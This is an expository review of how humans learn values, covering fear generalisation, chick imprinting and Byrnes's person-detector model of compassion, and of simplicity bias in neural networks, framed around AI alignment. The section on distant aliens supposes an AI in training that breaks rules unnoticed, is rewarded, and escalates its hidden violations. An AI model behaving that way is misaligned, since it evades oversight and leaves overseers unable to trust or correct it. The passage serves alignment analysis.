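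A second experiment made the number of people unequal. When following the learned rule meant saving the smaller group, participants tended to abandon it and save more lives. They had evidently learned what the experimenter would call correct, but they had not come to value fewer spots the way they valued people's lives, or they valued it very little. The stakes were imaginary in both experiments, so participants who were willing to follow the rule may only have been cooperating with the task.

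Experience can also change how people pursue values they already have. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, presented 13 realistic dilemmas to a total of 2,328 participants. In each dilemma, a moral rule favored one choice and weighing costs and benefits favored the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision and moved toward whichever way of deciding had produced better consequences. They learned how to act, but this learning relied on them already preferring some consequences to others.

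*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models moral development as two separate processes. The learner first infers from other people's choices how much weight they give to the welfare of different individuals. A second process then moves the learner's own values toward those people's values and toward consistency with the learner's own attachments. Without this second process, learning what other people care about would not change what the learner cares about.

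Personal attachments may explain some large moral changes better than examples of rules do. May points to the rise in acceptance of gay people in the United States over recent decades. Acceptance rose in most age groups and religious denominations, so the change did not come mainly from parents teaching children a more inclusive rule. May's explanation is that many people learned that a daughter, friend or coworker they already loved or respected was gay, and then had to reconcile those feelings with their beliefs about other gay people.

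## How do innate signals in the brain become concern for things they never detect?

People care about many things that no innate signal responds to. The genome can build circuits that react to a face or a gentle touch, but not circuits that react to an unfair contract, a famine on another continent or a child who will be born in 2150, because these don't reach the senses in any fixed form. Many adults have strong feelings about them anyway, so those feelings must depend on learning. But the experiences that train a child's sense of value involve particular people and things that were present. Several concepts fit those experiences, so we need to explain which one takes on the value.

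Laboratory work answers part of this question for simple reactions, such as fear of a shock. How learning leads from these reactions to compassion for strangers is still hypothetical. Steve Byrnes has extended his model of innate signals to cover it in some detail.

### Fear of a whole category

In a typical fear conditioning experiment, a person sees the same picture many times, and a mild electric shock often follows it. In *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011) instead showed 24 participants 40 different pictures of animals and 40 of tools, each only once and for six seconds. For some participants, half of the animals came with a shock to the wrist and none of the tools did. For the rest, it was the other way round. The experimenters didn't explain the pattern.

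Participants rated how strongly they expected a shock at each picture. Within the first 20 pictures, they came to expect shocks from one category and not the other. Electrodes on their palms showed that they also sweated more at pictures from the dangerous category. No picture appeared twice, so memorizing individual pictures could not have helped them. In a surprise memory test a day later, they recognized more pictures from the dangerous category, and they remembered those pictures equally well whether or not a shock had come with them.

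"Living thing" fits these labels as well as "animal" does. Participants could also have relied on a visual cue, since pictures of tools tend to contain more straight lines. Dunsmoor and colleagues made that harder by including fish, birds and insects as well as four-legged mammals. *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* gives stronger evidence that fear can spread without a shared appearance. Participants first learned to group arbitrary figures into two categories. They then received shocks with one figure and began to fear the others in its category too.

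It is less clear how the choice of examples affects the spread. In ordinary reasoning, people readily extend a fact about sparrows to other birds but are more cautious with a fact about penguins. *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized* (Dunsmoor and Murphy, 2014) reported that fear follows the same pattern, spreading from typical members of a category to atypical ones more than the reverse. The study had only 37 participants, and the effect appeared in how much they sweated but not in what they said they expected.

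Zaman, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog*, repeated the experiment with 74 people and a preregistered plan. Some participants got shocks with typical animals, such as a sparrow, a pigeon and a hummingbird, and others with atypical ones, such as a penguin, an emu and a cassowary. Each group then saw the other group's animals without shocks. Both groups expected more shocks from these animals than from animals in a safe category, but the groups did not differ reliably. Accounting for how typical each participant found the animals did not improve the predictions either. Kesim, Pittig and Wong (2024), in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, found that people took precautions more widely after training on atypical examples, the opposite of the original pattern.

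So people's expectations spread through a category, but typicality poorly predicts how far. The bodily reaction spreads less reliably. In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, participants sweated no more at new members of the dangerous category than at safe animals. This result may differ from the 2011 one because Zaman's participants trained on only three animals, while the 2011 participants saw 40 varied members of the dangerous category.

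### What chicks follow

A newly hatched chick quickly becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees and follows it around. Biologists call this filial imprinting. The object is normally the chick's mother, but it can be a plastic cylinder. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* states that 15 minutes of exposure is enough to create a preference.

Chicks also have preferences before they have seen anything, which researchers study by hatching chicks in the dark. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, experimenters took apart a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird resembling the chicken's wild ancestor, and showed chicks the pieces in various arrangements. The head and neck attracted the chicks, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile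 features in young animals*, found that chicks also approach things that are red and large.

These inborn detectors are crude. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks approached points of light that moved like a walking hen, but they also approached points that moved like a walking cat. Such a detector works because the first large, moving animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother. Early exposure then teaches the chick what its own mother looks like. This exposure produces a stronger attachment when the chick would have approached the object anyway.

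The inborn preference and the learned one also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. When experimenters destroyed a forebrain region that imprinting depends on, chicks that had imprinted on a colored box lost their preference for it, while chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl lost only part of theirs. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* adds that no forebrain lesion has yet removed the inborn preference, which probably depends on older pathways beneath the forebrain. Human newborns show a similar preference for faces, though it is hard to rule out that they learned it in their first few hours.

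Imprinting can even attach to an abstract relation. *Filial Imprinting* describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape and later preferred a new matching pair to a new mismatched pair. Ducklings that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred the mismatched one. Neither new pair contained the original objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ducklings cared more about the relation or about those objects.

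### The person-detector hypothesis

Imprinting attaches an animal to something it has seen, but people also care about people they will never meet. Byrnes argues that this is hard to explain because the brain builds its concepts by learning. The genome cannot specify which pattern of neurons will come to represent "my sister is in pain", so it cannot simply connect that pattern to a feeling. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes proposed a solution in 2024 and released a revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). In outline, the mechanism works like this:

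1. Circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus react to crude signs of a person, such as a face, a way of walking, a voice or a touch. Any of these turns on a "person" signal.
2. A predictor, probably in the amygdala or a nearby region, receives the concepts that are active in the cortex and learns which of them go with the signal.
3. The predictor learns only while the senses provide evidence of a person. At other times it keeps running but does not change.
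4. The predictor can turn on the "person" signal by itself, so thinking about an absent friend has some of the same effects as seeing her.
5. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body's feelings. Any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment then reflects how the other person seems to feel. Another predictor, which learned from the individual's own pleasure and displeasure, responds to it.
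6. The brain converts the other person's apparent feeling into a reward or a punishment.

The size of the reward depends on how important the encounter seems, and its sign depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy. Byrnes presents this as a circuit diagram, but a simplified formula captures it:

reward = g × a × f × p

Here g is 1 if the "person" signal is on and 0 if it is off, a is how much seems to be at stake, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is the other's apparent pleasure, or displeasure if negative. If a, f and p all have magnitude 1, a friend's pain gives a reward of −1 and an enemy's pain gives +1. A bacterium gives 0 whatever happens to it, because it never turns on the "person" signal.

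Pausing learning in step 3 keeps the brain from labeling thoughts about absent people as "no person". When someone thinks about a friend abroad, the detectors find nobody there. If the predictor learned from thousands of such moments, it would learn that only people within sight or hearing count. Because the pause leaves these cases unlabeled, the predictor extends to them what it learned from people who were present, but the pause doesn't determine how it does so.

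Step 3 also creates a problem if taken literally. If the predictor learned only when a person was there, every example would have the label "person", and a predictor that responded to everything would fit them all. It also needs examples without a person, such as chairs and trees. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which gives a fuller account, suggests a solution in its example about fear of spiders, where the predictor learns whenever attention is on the senses and pauses during daydreams. If the person predictor worked the same way, looking at a chair would give it an example without a person.

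Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) why the predictor has to influence the reward itself. Suppose that seeing a large spider brings a reward of −1. The thought of a spider behind the sofa resembles that sight, so it also starts with a value of −1. No innate detector can respond to a hidden spider, so without the predictor's influence the thought would bring a reward of 0. Temporal-difference learning with α = ½ would then reduce the thought's value to −0.5, then −0.25, and to about −0.001 after ten occasions. People would learn to feel better about a spider just by closing their eyes. If a predictor responds to the thought and produces a real punishment of −1 each time, the value stays at −1. Compassion for absent people would fade in the same way without a predictor to renew it.

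The same circuit could make people care about norms. People who make eye contact or say hello are usually thinking about the person they are greeting, so the circuit is often active when another person seems pleased or displeased with them. This would train a desire for approval. Byrnes suggests that norm-following and pride in one's virtues grow out of this desire. The desire could also explain part of people's concern for fairness.

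Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors and fairly confident about the role of attention, but calls the compassion circuit speculative. Research on chicks supports the idea that crude inborn detectors coexist with separate learning circuits, and research on fear shows that an innate signal can train reactions to a whole category. Neither line of research bears on steps 5 and 6. Some evidence for the friend-or-enemy step comes from Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free a trapped rat only when they feel friendly toward it. But Byrnes points out that the rats might simply enjoy hearing another rat's happy squeaks. Nobody has located the "person" signal in the brain. Byrnes suggests looking for it by finding the face detector and tracing which cells it connects to.

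### The distant aliens

Byrnes tests the idea with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), an essay about how an AI that learned like a brain would acquire its goals. An all-powerful being makes him a series of offers involving aliens so far away that nothing they do could affect him. He accepts the first, which protects 100,000 people from HIV in return for putting a speck of dust in one alien's eye. The offers get worse each day, until he could get a bubble tea for his spouse by destroying a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He refuses that offer, even though nobody would find out if he accepted.

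He compares this to an AI in training whose rewards depend only on its visible behavior. It breaks a rule slightly, nobody notices, and it achieves its goal. After enough such episodes, it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is good, and its violations grow. Byrnes thinks he would not change this way because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, so the offers have a downside for him even when they have no outside consequences.

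It is surprising that he feels this, because the aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off his person detectors even if they were in the same room. On his account, the predictor learned from human company to respond to something in the thought, such as the idea of someone suffering. It doesn't learn from thoughts about absent beings, so nothing corrects this response afterward.

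If the predictor learns whenever he is attending to his senses, meeting the aliens could weaken his compassion for them. His detectors would not react to a gurgling alien, so the encounter would count as an example without a person. An experiment could test whether something like this happens with real animals that lack recognizable faces.

The case shows what the hypothesis would explain, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis because it rests on one person's report about an imaginary choice. A commenter on the essay guessed that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep accepting the offers, and argued that people behave well mainly because they depend on each other and often get caught. Byrnes agreed. He uses human compassion to show that such a motive is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

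He has since corrected part of the argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he writes that he had connected kindness too closely with pausing the predictor's updates. A pause alone produces things like phobias. If the mere idea of a spider causes alarm, the alarm can confirm itself and survive thousands of harmless encounters. It persists for much the same reason as his compassion for the aliens, but it isn't kind. The alien case involves kindness because the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. If the paused predictor had instead learned to respond to the prospect of getting caught, it would make someone cautious, but they would still destroy the planet once they were sure that nobody could find out.

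### Who falls inside the circle

The hypothesis also has to explain why people differ so much in whom they care about. Byrnes's *Notes* describes compassion as reliably extending to family members and not to bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ on cases in between, such as whether they care about the feelings of flies. These are everyday observations rather than survey results, though few people would dispute them.

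| Case | Common reaction | What the hypothesis would say |
|---|---|---|
| A brother who is abroad | Most people care about him | The predictor learned from his presence and responds to thoughts of him |
| Bacteria | Hardly anyone cares | They have nothing in common with the people who trained the predictor |
| A bee | People differ | The resemblance is slight, so attention and company can tip the result |
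| A teddy bear | Some people feel sorry for it | It has a face, so the detectors respond although it feels nothing |
| An enemy | Many people are glad when he suffers | The predictor responds, but the sign of the reward is reversed |

*Social drives 1* offers several further explanations for indifference to a fellow human. An onlooker may not be thinking about the other person, or may focus on something like a deformity instead of the face. The onlooker may also see the other person as unimportant or wrongly believe that they are fine. Sympathy also creates a motive for indifference, because it makes another's suffering unpleasant to think about. Looking away is often the easiest way to end the unpleasantness, so a strong sympathetic reaction can lead to less help.

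Because sympathy can fail in so many ways, the hypothesis can explain almost any pattern of concern after the fact. It does predict, however, that nobody will enjoy the suffering of a bacterium, because the reversal for enemies only works when the "person" signal is on. A harder test would compare an animal that feels pain but has no visible face with a robot that has a face but feels nothing. If the hypothesis is right, people's first reactions should favor the robot, even when they know which one feels pain, though their considered opinions might favor the animal.

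Personal and social influences appear even in simple cases. Byrnes describes people who stop thinking of bees as little machines after they read a blog post or their friends start caring about bees. He also speculates that adults in the ancient Near East reacted to realistic images as if the images were alive, and that this changed between about 1300 and 800 BC. People there fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, culture affects even whether a carved face triggers a social reaction.

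### Slavery, meat and the role of culture

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that Byrnes gives innate drives too much credit. In this view, people learn much of their morality from culture, which also reflects the benefits of cooperation and the results of deliberate reasoning. People reason their way to a broader principle and, with enough exposure, come to feel it. Utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness equally, would be an example. The commenter considers it deeply unnatural to human instincts and says hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century.

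The commenter argues that compassion often fails even when the victims are close by. The commenter says that almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, though many people lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day, and that few people today have moral objections to eating meat, despite the suffering of farm animals. The claim about slavery is overstated, if only because it ignores what enslaved people thought. But many slaveholders did see enslaved people's faces and hear their voices every day without caring much. If person detectors and their predictors were enough to produce compassion, slavery should have troubled those slaveholders far more.

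Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. They mostly copy the habits and preferences of those they admire. He also thinks that "profoundly unnatural" goes too far. Successful moral movements, whether they promote charity or xenophobia, draw on feelings that people already have, such as compassion, indignation or spite. No movement campaigns for something that stirs no such feeling, like trees having an even number of leaves. He calls the question of which feelings win out complicated and "perhaps underdetermined".

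On this account, innate signals still leave a lot unexplained. Innate drives cannot explain why opinion about slavery changed enormously between 1750 and 1900, because human genes hardly changed in that time. Person detectors cannot explain why many people cherish dogs and eat pigs, since both animals have faces and voices. The example of the leaves shows a limit on what culture can make people care about, but a very loose one.

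Byrnes also points to twin studies. Identical twins who grow up in different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as twins who grow up together. This suggests parents have less influence than people assume. The studies reveal little about the effect of culture, because twins in the same country grow up with the same laws and food, and mostly the same opinions about who matters. Byrnes accepts that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who lived among the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon, the twin would probably have had quite different goals.

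### Which extensions are common to nearly everyone

Some extensions are predictable because people have similar innate signals and similar training examples. For instance, nearly every child spends its early years close to a few people who look after it. An observer who knew nothing about someone's culture could guess that the person cares about the people they grew up with, even when those people are away, and doesn't care about bacteria. The observer could also guess that a few bad experiences with varied members of a category would make the person wary of the rest.

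To predict someone's feelings about insects, farm animals, foreigners or enemies, the observer would need to know a lot more, such as whom the person admires and what their society eats. Two people can have the same concept of a bee and the same beliefs about what bees feel, and still react differently to a dying one, so it is risky to infer what someone values from their concepts.

People not yet born are a difficult case for the hypothesis. They are as human as anyone's family, so a predictor that responds to the idea of a person should respond to them. But someone may encounter a policy that will give them cleaner water only as a figure in a report, which brings no particular person to mind. That reader might feel nothing about the figure, then care a great deal after imagining one child drinking from a tap. If so, the reader's reaction to an abstract case would depend on how it was described,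 even though the facts and the reader's concepts stayed the same.

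## Why do neural networks favor simple features, and when is the simple one wrong?

When several features of the input predict the labels, neural networks tend to rely on the simplest one and often ignore the rest. Researchers call this simplicity bias. People start life with crude detectors for faces and voices, which make some features easier to learn than others. An artificial network usually starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and has no such detectors, but it still learns some features more readily than others. Simplicity bias helps explain why networks large enough to memorize all their training examples usually learn a general rule instead. It also explains many of their mistakes, because the simplest feature may only correlate with the intended concept.

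*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on color gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. A rule based on shape could get nearly all pictures right but is harder to learn.

### What counts as simple

Color seems simpler than shape, but researchers have measured simplicity in several ways. The most general measure is description length, the length of the shortest computer program that can carry out a rule. No general method exists for finding that program, so researchers can only estimate its length. Counting the input features a rule uses is easier. Aaronson and colleagues do this and call a rule sparse if it needs only a few features. Shah and colleagues instead count the straight pieces in a rule's boundary between two classes. The simplest boundary is a single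 cutoff. If the values of a feature alternate between the classes in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

Other measures of simplicity depend on how a network learns. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on pictures of large and small shapes in red and blue. When they increased the contrast between the two colors, the generators learned color in fewer training steps. Increasing the difference in size likewise helped them learn size sooner. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it early. A feature can also be simple because it is easy to extract from the input. Even a network with random weights responds differently to red and blue pictures, so it needs little training to use color.

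*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) argues that all these measures reflect how much information it takes to describe a rule, so they should usually agree except in specially constructed cases. Paren's own experiments use a case in which they disagree. In the parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. For a string of 16 bits, there are 12,870 ways to choose the eight positions, so specifying them takes less than 14 bits. An 18-bit version takes only about two bits more. But a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learned the 16-bit version reliably from 8,000 examples and got only 76 percent of new cases right on the 18-bit version. Rules with descriptions of nearly the same length can therefore differ a lot in how hard they are to learn, and that difficulty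 is the better guide to what a network will do.

Each training step changes the weights roughly in proportion to the errors that remain, so what a network learns early affects what it learns later. Once an easy feature predicts the labels, few errors are left, and training does little to move the network toward a harder feature that predicts them equally well.

### The experiments of 2020

Shah and colleagues tested this with pictures that were half handwritten digit and half small photograph. Every picture in one class paired a zero with a car, and every picture in the other paired a one with a truck. Either half alone was enough to do the task well. A network that saw only the photographs got 95.4 percent right.

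Networks of four standard designs, trained on the combined pictures, all reached 100 percent accuracy by using only the digit. Shah and colleagues showed this by shuffling one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the photographs did not change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. When the experimenters removed it, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and got every case right, so the complex features had been learnable all along. They also proved that training makes a small network with one hidden layer rely almost exclusively on the simple feature.

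In one of their experiments, the simple feature could predict only 95 percent of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95 percent of new cases right. They did better on their training examples, which means they memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature that would have predicted them.

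In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a way to predict which feature a network would favor. They made pictures of shapes that varied in color and texture. Before training a network, they checked how accurately a simple linear formula could read each feature from the activity in the network's upper layers. Color was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented color much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. In some cases, the less favored feature became harder to read than it had been before training.

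Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would rely on an easy feature over a more accurate one. The inputs were 32-bit strings. The hard feature required computing an XOR and matched the label 90 percent of the time, but networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80 percent of the time. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) later called how easily a feature can be extracted its "availability" and varied it separately from accuracy. It gives a mathematical argument that a network with one nonlinear hidden layer will favor available features more than their accuracy justifies, while a purely linear network will not.

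These results also explain why separately trained networks can agree on the wrong concept. Hermann and Lampinen compared the internal representations of networks that had learned the same task from different starting points. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.62 for networks trained on shape and 0.41 for networks trained on texture, the harder task. Shah and colleagues averaged the answers of several independently trained networks, but the combined system still ignored every complex feature.

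### Simple for which network?

The bias also depends on the network's design. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, added an extra layer of pixels to ordinary photographs. A single straight boundary could separate the two classes using the extra pixels alone, so by Shah's measure this was the simplest possible feature. A plain network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, always used it. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, used it only when their design made its pattern easy to detect. Otherwise they used the photographs, even though this gave them lower accuracy on new pictures.

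So a geometrically simple feature can be hard for a particular network, much as Goodman argued that simplicity depends on the language. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reexamined the pictures of digits and photographs. It treated the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as a network's most important features, and found networks that did use the photographs. The extreme result of 2020 may therefore depend on the training methods and on how researchers define a feature.

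### When a stronger bias helps

Simplicity bias can also improve performance on new data. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, strengthened the bias of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, by smoothing the function that each neuron applies to its input. This made the model less sensitive to fine detail relative to broad patterns. They then trained it further to sort small photographs into ten categories. Its accuracy on a newer collection of photographs in the same categories rose from 90.2 to 92.3 percent. But its accuracy fell from 41.2 to 26.6 percent on pictures that a common method of attack had altered slightly to cause mistakes.

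Chang and colleagues' results for photographs of wild animals in unfamiliar locations are less clear. At the setting they judged best for this task, one version of the model improved from 27.5 to 30.9 on a 100-point scale, while a smaller version fell from 27.4 to 27.0. A third version, a Transformer, rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether they strengthened its bias or weakened it. Because the score rose either way, the gain is probably noise, or at least isn't evidence that either direction is better.

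Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a search procedure to find an activation function for each task. For image recognition, the search produced functions almost identical to the standard ones, so the usual bias toward simplicity was close to the best available. For several other tasks, it produced functions that favored more complex rules and performed better.

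In Paren's parity experiments, the bias toward simple features both helped and hurt Transformers. When some labels were wrong, Transformers were more likely than plain networks to learn the underlying rule instead of memorizing the errors. But they had more trouble with complex rules. In one experiment, five weak features each matched the label 60 percent of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fit the training data almost perfectly but often failed to use the strong feature when it was ten or more bits long. With a constant supply of new examples, the plain networks improved, while the Transformers often did worse. The Transformers were about 35 times as large and were trained with different settings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of their design.

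These results fit the view that a stronger bias toward simple features helps when the intended concept is easier for the network to learn than the correlates and the noise, and hurts when a correlate is easier. In natural images, the intended concept may often be the easiest to learn, since an object's broad outline is more stable than its fine detail. We can't tell from image experiments whether this also holds for concepts like "is better off".

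### A theory based on compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when a network will move from one feature to another. Suppose you want to send a friend the labels for a set of pictures that the friend already has. You could send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. A crude rule is short but needs many corrections, and a detailed rule is long but needs few. The theory is that a trained network approximates the rule that makes the whole message shortest. It minimizes

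L(p) + N × D(p)

Here p is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible label, L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the message needs because p predicts less accurately than the best possible rule. Only the second term grows with N.

Imagine training a network on scenes of people getting help. "Smiles" is a cheap correlate, which costs 100 bits to describe and 0.30 extra bits per label. "Is better off" is the intended concept, which costs 400 bits and 0.05 extra bits per label. It isn't perfect, because some judges are stricter than others. A third model uses every available cue, including background details that reveal which judge gave the label. It costs 2,400 bits and needs no extra bits per label. The total costs are as follows:

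| Training examples | "smiles" | "is better off" | Every cue | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 425 | 2,400 | "smiles" |
| 1,200 | 460 | 460 | 2,400 | tie between "smiles" and "is better off" |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 900 | 2,400 | "is better off" |
| 40,000 | 12,100 | 2,400 | 2,400 | tie between "is better off" and every cue |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 5,400 | 2,400 | every cue |

The number of examples at which one rule overtakes another is the difference in L divided by the difference in D. The intended concept overtakes the correlate at 300/0.25 = 1,200 examples, and the model with every cue overtakes the intended concept at 2,000/0.05 = 40,000. The network learns the intended concept only between these two numbers. With fewer examples it relies on smiles, and with more it learns the habits of particular judges, which will cause errors if the judges change.

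To use the theory, Marty and colleagues need to measure L for a real network. They train networks on gradually larger datasets in which only one feature is informative. At each stage, they record how much worse the network predicts the next batch than a fully trained one does. Adding up these differences gives an estimate of L. A feature therefore has a short description in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. The estimate depends on the learner, so the same feature can have different description lengths for different networks.

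### The digit-image test

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those 5 or above. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its color matched the label 75 percent of the time. As the theory predicted, networks relied on color when they had few training examples and on shape when they had more.

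In another setup, the experimenters flipped 15 percent of the labels, so the digit's shape gave the right label only 85 percent of the time. They also split the pictures into two equally common groups in which each color indicated opposite labels, so color alone was useless. A column of pixels at the edge of each picture held one of 100 patterns, 50 for each group. A network that memorized the patterns could tell which group a picture belonged to and then read the label from its color. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of examples and switched to the patterns and color when trained on more, so a user who cared about digits would have been better off with the moderate number.

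The experimenters then varied the accuracy of the features and the number of patterns. They compared the number of examples at which the networks switched with the number the theory predicted. The predicted and observed numbers were close, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when color was less accurate, and switched away from shape later when there were more patterns.

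This is good evidence that how hard each feature is to learn separately predicts which one a network will favor when they compete. It is weaker evidence that anyone could predict the favored feature from a description of the features alone, because the experimenters measured L by first training the same kind of network on each feature. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the experimenters could separate the features cleanly. Real networks switched between features gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Nobody can yet isolate "is better off" in a collection of human judgments and measure its difficulty in this way.

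The theory can explain Hermann and Lampinen's result, although the 2020 experiments in which networks ignored a more accurate feature may seem to conflict with it. Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 examples. Encoding the labels takes about 0.25 more bits per label with a feature that matches 80 percent of them than with one that matches 90 percent. Over 256 examples, the difference is about 65 bits, so the theory predicts that a network will use the easy feature if the hard one takes more than 65 extra bits to learn.

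The result from Shah and colleagues is a harder test of the theory. Their simple feature gave no information about a tenth of the cases, so encoding the labels with it takes an extra 0.1 bits per label. While a network is still learning a complex feature, each label takes up to 1 extra bit. The theory therefore predicts that the network will keep the simple feature if learning a complex one takes more than roughly a tenth of the training set. Shah and colleagues showed that the whole set was enough to learn the complex features, but not how small a part would suffice. Until someone measures this, the result neither supports nor refutes the theory.

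Paren's experiments show that the compression theory can fail for a network that stops training too soon, because the theory describes the rule a network should end up with. With a fixed number of training steps, a Transformer got 76 percent of new cases right on the 18-bit parity task after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50 percent, which is chance, after training on 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the examples, the Transformer got a perfect score with 80,000.

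### When both concepts fit perfectly

When the training data can't distinguish two concepts, the theory predicts that the simpler one wins however much data the designer adds. Suppose a smile accompanies every benefit in the training scenes and never appears without one, and leave aside the differences between judges. "Smiles" and "is better off" then predict every label equally well, so D is 0 for both. Their totals are therefore 100 and 400 bits for any number of examples N, and "smiles" wins.

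Bayes' rule gives the same result, because each extra bit of description length halves a hypothesis's prior probability. If the correlate's description is 300 bits shorter than the intended concept's, the prior odds favor the correlate by 2³⁰⁰ to 1, and only examples where the two disagree can overcome those odds.

Even rare cases where the two concepts diverge can eventually favor the intended one. Suppose one scene in 10,000 has a smile without a benefit or a benefit without a smile, and its label follows the benefit. A rule based on smiles then needs about 0.0015 extra bits to encode each label. An ideal compressor would switch to the intended concept after roughly 204,000 examples, about 20 of which are diverging cases. A real network might instead memorize those 20 exceptions, as networks seem to have done with the exceptions in the experiment with the 95-percent feature.

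The preference for simple features helps when the intended concept is the easier one to learn. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures that all contain a red pixel. It gains nothing from also learning to reverse its answer when the pixel is yellow, and more pictures like these won't push it toward that rule. When the labels fit both concepts perfectly, the result depends on which concept is easier for that particular network to learn. Earlier training can change this by teaching the network parts of a concept, which makes the rest easier to learn.

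### A guarantee for sparse rules

The compression theory predicts which rule a network will learn. Aaronson and colleagues ask when a learned rule will work on data from a different source. They assume that each case has n features and that both the true rule and the learned one depend on at most k of them. They prove that, with high probability, every such rule that fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most ε on the new data, provided that the number of examples is at least of order

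(d + k log n) / ε

and the new data satisfy a condition described below. Here d, known as the VC dimension, measures how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of cases that the allowed rules could label in every possible way if they used only k given features. The expression leaves out a constant and another logarithmic factor.

The number of available features has little effect on the number of examples needed, because it appears only inside a logarithm. With d = 20, k = 10 and an error rate of 1 percent, the expression gives about 8,900 examples for a thousand features and 15,800 for a million.

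The features that either rule uses must have the same joint distribution in the new data as in training, but all other features can change freely. For example, if both rules use only an animal's ears and snout, the backgrounds can change completely.

The distribution must match on the features that the learned rule uses, as well as on those that the true rule uses. In the red-pixel example, if cats and dogs stay as common as before but the pixel turns yellow in every picture, the XOR rule is wrong every time. The theorem does not rule this out, because the learned rule uses the pixel, whose distribution has changed.

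A change in the joint distribution of two features can mislead a learner even if each feature stays as common as before. Suppose half of the people in the training scenes are better off and smiling, and the other half are neither. In the new scenes, half are still better off and half are still smiling, but the two are unrelated. A learner that tracks smiles instead of who is better off is now wrong half the time.

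Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparse rules on census data. They used logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were trained on people in California and tested on other Californians and on people in Texas. The researchers adjusted a penalty to control how many of the 711 columns of data a model used.

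| Columns used, on average | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest models were slightly better than the 102-column ones in California but more than nine points worse in Texas. Testing only in California would not have revealed this problem. The sparsest models did poorly in both states, so the best rule was fairly sparse but not the sparsest. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because nobody knows which features truly determine income, and Aaronson and colleagues compared feature distributions only one feature at a time.

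### Why abstract cases often break the condition

An abstract case often changes the features a learned rule depends on. In the training scenes of people getting help, every benefit comes with a smile, but a policy that will provide cleaner water to people not yet born offers a benefit without a smile. If the learned rule uses smiles, the joint distribution has changed and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

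The theorem does allow for some abstract cases. If the learned rule uses only "is better off", the presence of faces can change freely, because the condition covers only how often people are better off. Even if that frequency changes, the rule will remain accurate because it is the true rule. The guarantee therefore depends on which rule the network learned, and a designer can't determine that from the training labels alone.

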